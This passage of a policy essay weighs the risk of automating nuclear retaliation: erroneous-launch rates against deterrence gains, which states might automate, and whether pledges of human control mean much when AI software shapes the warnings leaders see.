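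The person may also fail to act on a real attack. Suppose this happens 20% of the time, because the person doubts the warning, cannot bear to launch, or is dead. Retaliation is then 80% likely instead of certain. The attacker in the earlier example would attack only if the chance of retaliation were below 9%, so it would still be deterred. By removing the person, the country would accept many more erroneous launches without gaining any deterrence against this attacker.

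Full automation could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough attacks. It adds 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019 erroneous launches a year. An erroneous launch or an enemy attack would probably start a nuclear war, so if the two are equally bad, automation has to prevent 0.019 attacks a year to break even, or about one every 53 years. If attacks would be rarer than that with a person in charge, automation makes nuclear war more likely even if it deters all of them. No country has yet attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons, which suggests that such attacks are rarer than one every 53 years, though a record of less than 80 years is too short to be sure.

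The trigger may matter more than whether a person approves the launch. Herman Kahn's machine and Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than missiles in flight. If waiting for explosions reduced false signals to one in 5,000 years, a fully automatic system would launch in error less often than the careful person in the table. The American proposal and the Russian system in the experiments would act on warning of an attack, before any explosion.

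Switching a system on only in a crisis also reduces the risk of error, but by less than it seems. If the system is on 1% of the time, an error expected once in 50 years of continuous use would be expected once in 5,000 years. But if false signals are ten times as common in a crisis, it would be expected once in 500 years. Both sides would also have their systems on at the same time, so a mistaken attack by one could trigger retaliation by the other.

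### Which states would be tempted

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the states least sure their nuclear forces would survive a first strike are the most likely to automate them dangerously. A government that sees a 90% chance that someone would survive to order retaliation is well above the 9% threshold and already has all the deterrence it needs. If it thinks the chance is only 5%, automating retaliation could prevent an attack, and even a high risk of error may seem worth accepting.

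He names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might feel this way. Russia may too, because its conventional forces are weaker than America's and it might need nuclear weapons earlier in a war. It has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. By contrast, the general in charge of American bombers said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21. Autocrats have another reason to automate, since a machine can't refuse an order or join a coup. But they also dislike giving up control, so it is hard to say whether autocracy makes automation more likely.

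Horowitz also sets out the counterargument that the risks of AI may make leaders cautious. Armed forces test important systems and reject those they can't trust. A government that knows its warning software could be hacked, or has never been tested in a real attack, has a strong reason to keep people in charge. Better software might also detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think.

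But caution depends on leaders knowing the risks. Horowitz expects the greatest danger early on, when people overestimate how well a new technology works. The Soviet case fits both sides of the argument, because a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike built an automated system but, by Hoffman's account, was too cautious to let it launch on its own.

If Horowitz is right, a state that does not threaten its rivals' ability to retaliate can make them less likely to automate. Lowther and McGiffin write that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. A state that uses drones and sensors to track a rival's launchers and submarines sends the opposite signal, even if it bought the equipment only for defence.

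### Pledges of human control

Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers that have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. The first three made theirs in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not list North Korea or Pakistan. Horowitz's argument suggests that most of the states that have made these commitments are the ones that need them least.

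By late 2026 the US–China statement was still not backed by a treaty. In August Schwartz and Horowitz described it as an informal agreement and called for a legally binding one that would include more nuclear-armed states and that each party would also write into its own law. They concede that such an agreement would be hard to verify, but think that breaking a formal promise would have more serious consequences. The understanding Bessent announced in November, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, would presumably cover a nuclear launch, but it added no written commitment.

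The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient, because states have no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding one another to account. Without agreed definitions, the manual mode in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal satisfies any of the pledges, even if the president only accepts the option on the screen. They argue that even the automatic mode does not give AI the authority to decide, since the president will have chosen the responses in advance. But a president who chose a response in advance has not judged whether the warning that triggers it is real.

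A pledge that only requires human approval can be met by a person who rejects 95% of false signals or by one who rejects none. How many a person rejects depends largely on what other information they can see. In June 1980 American officers could compare the false warning with data straight from the sensors. If the same software had merged the satellite and radar data, estimated the chance of an attack and written the briefing, a president who doubted the briefing would have had little to check it against. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has distracted researchers and governments from more realistic threats. Those threats surely include a leader launching weapons because of a machine's mistake.

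The American commitment of 2022 goes further than the US–China statement because it also covers the actions that inform the president. But a watch officer who approves a machine's summary without seeing the underlying data would seem to satisfy it. A stronger pledge would guarantee the decision-maker access to at least one source of warning that has not passed through the same software, and to someone trained to interpret it. Other countries could not easily verify this pledge either, but keeping it would protect a government from its own false alarms even if its rivals promised nothing.
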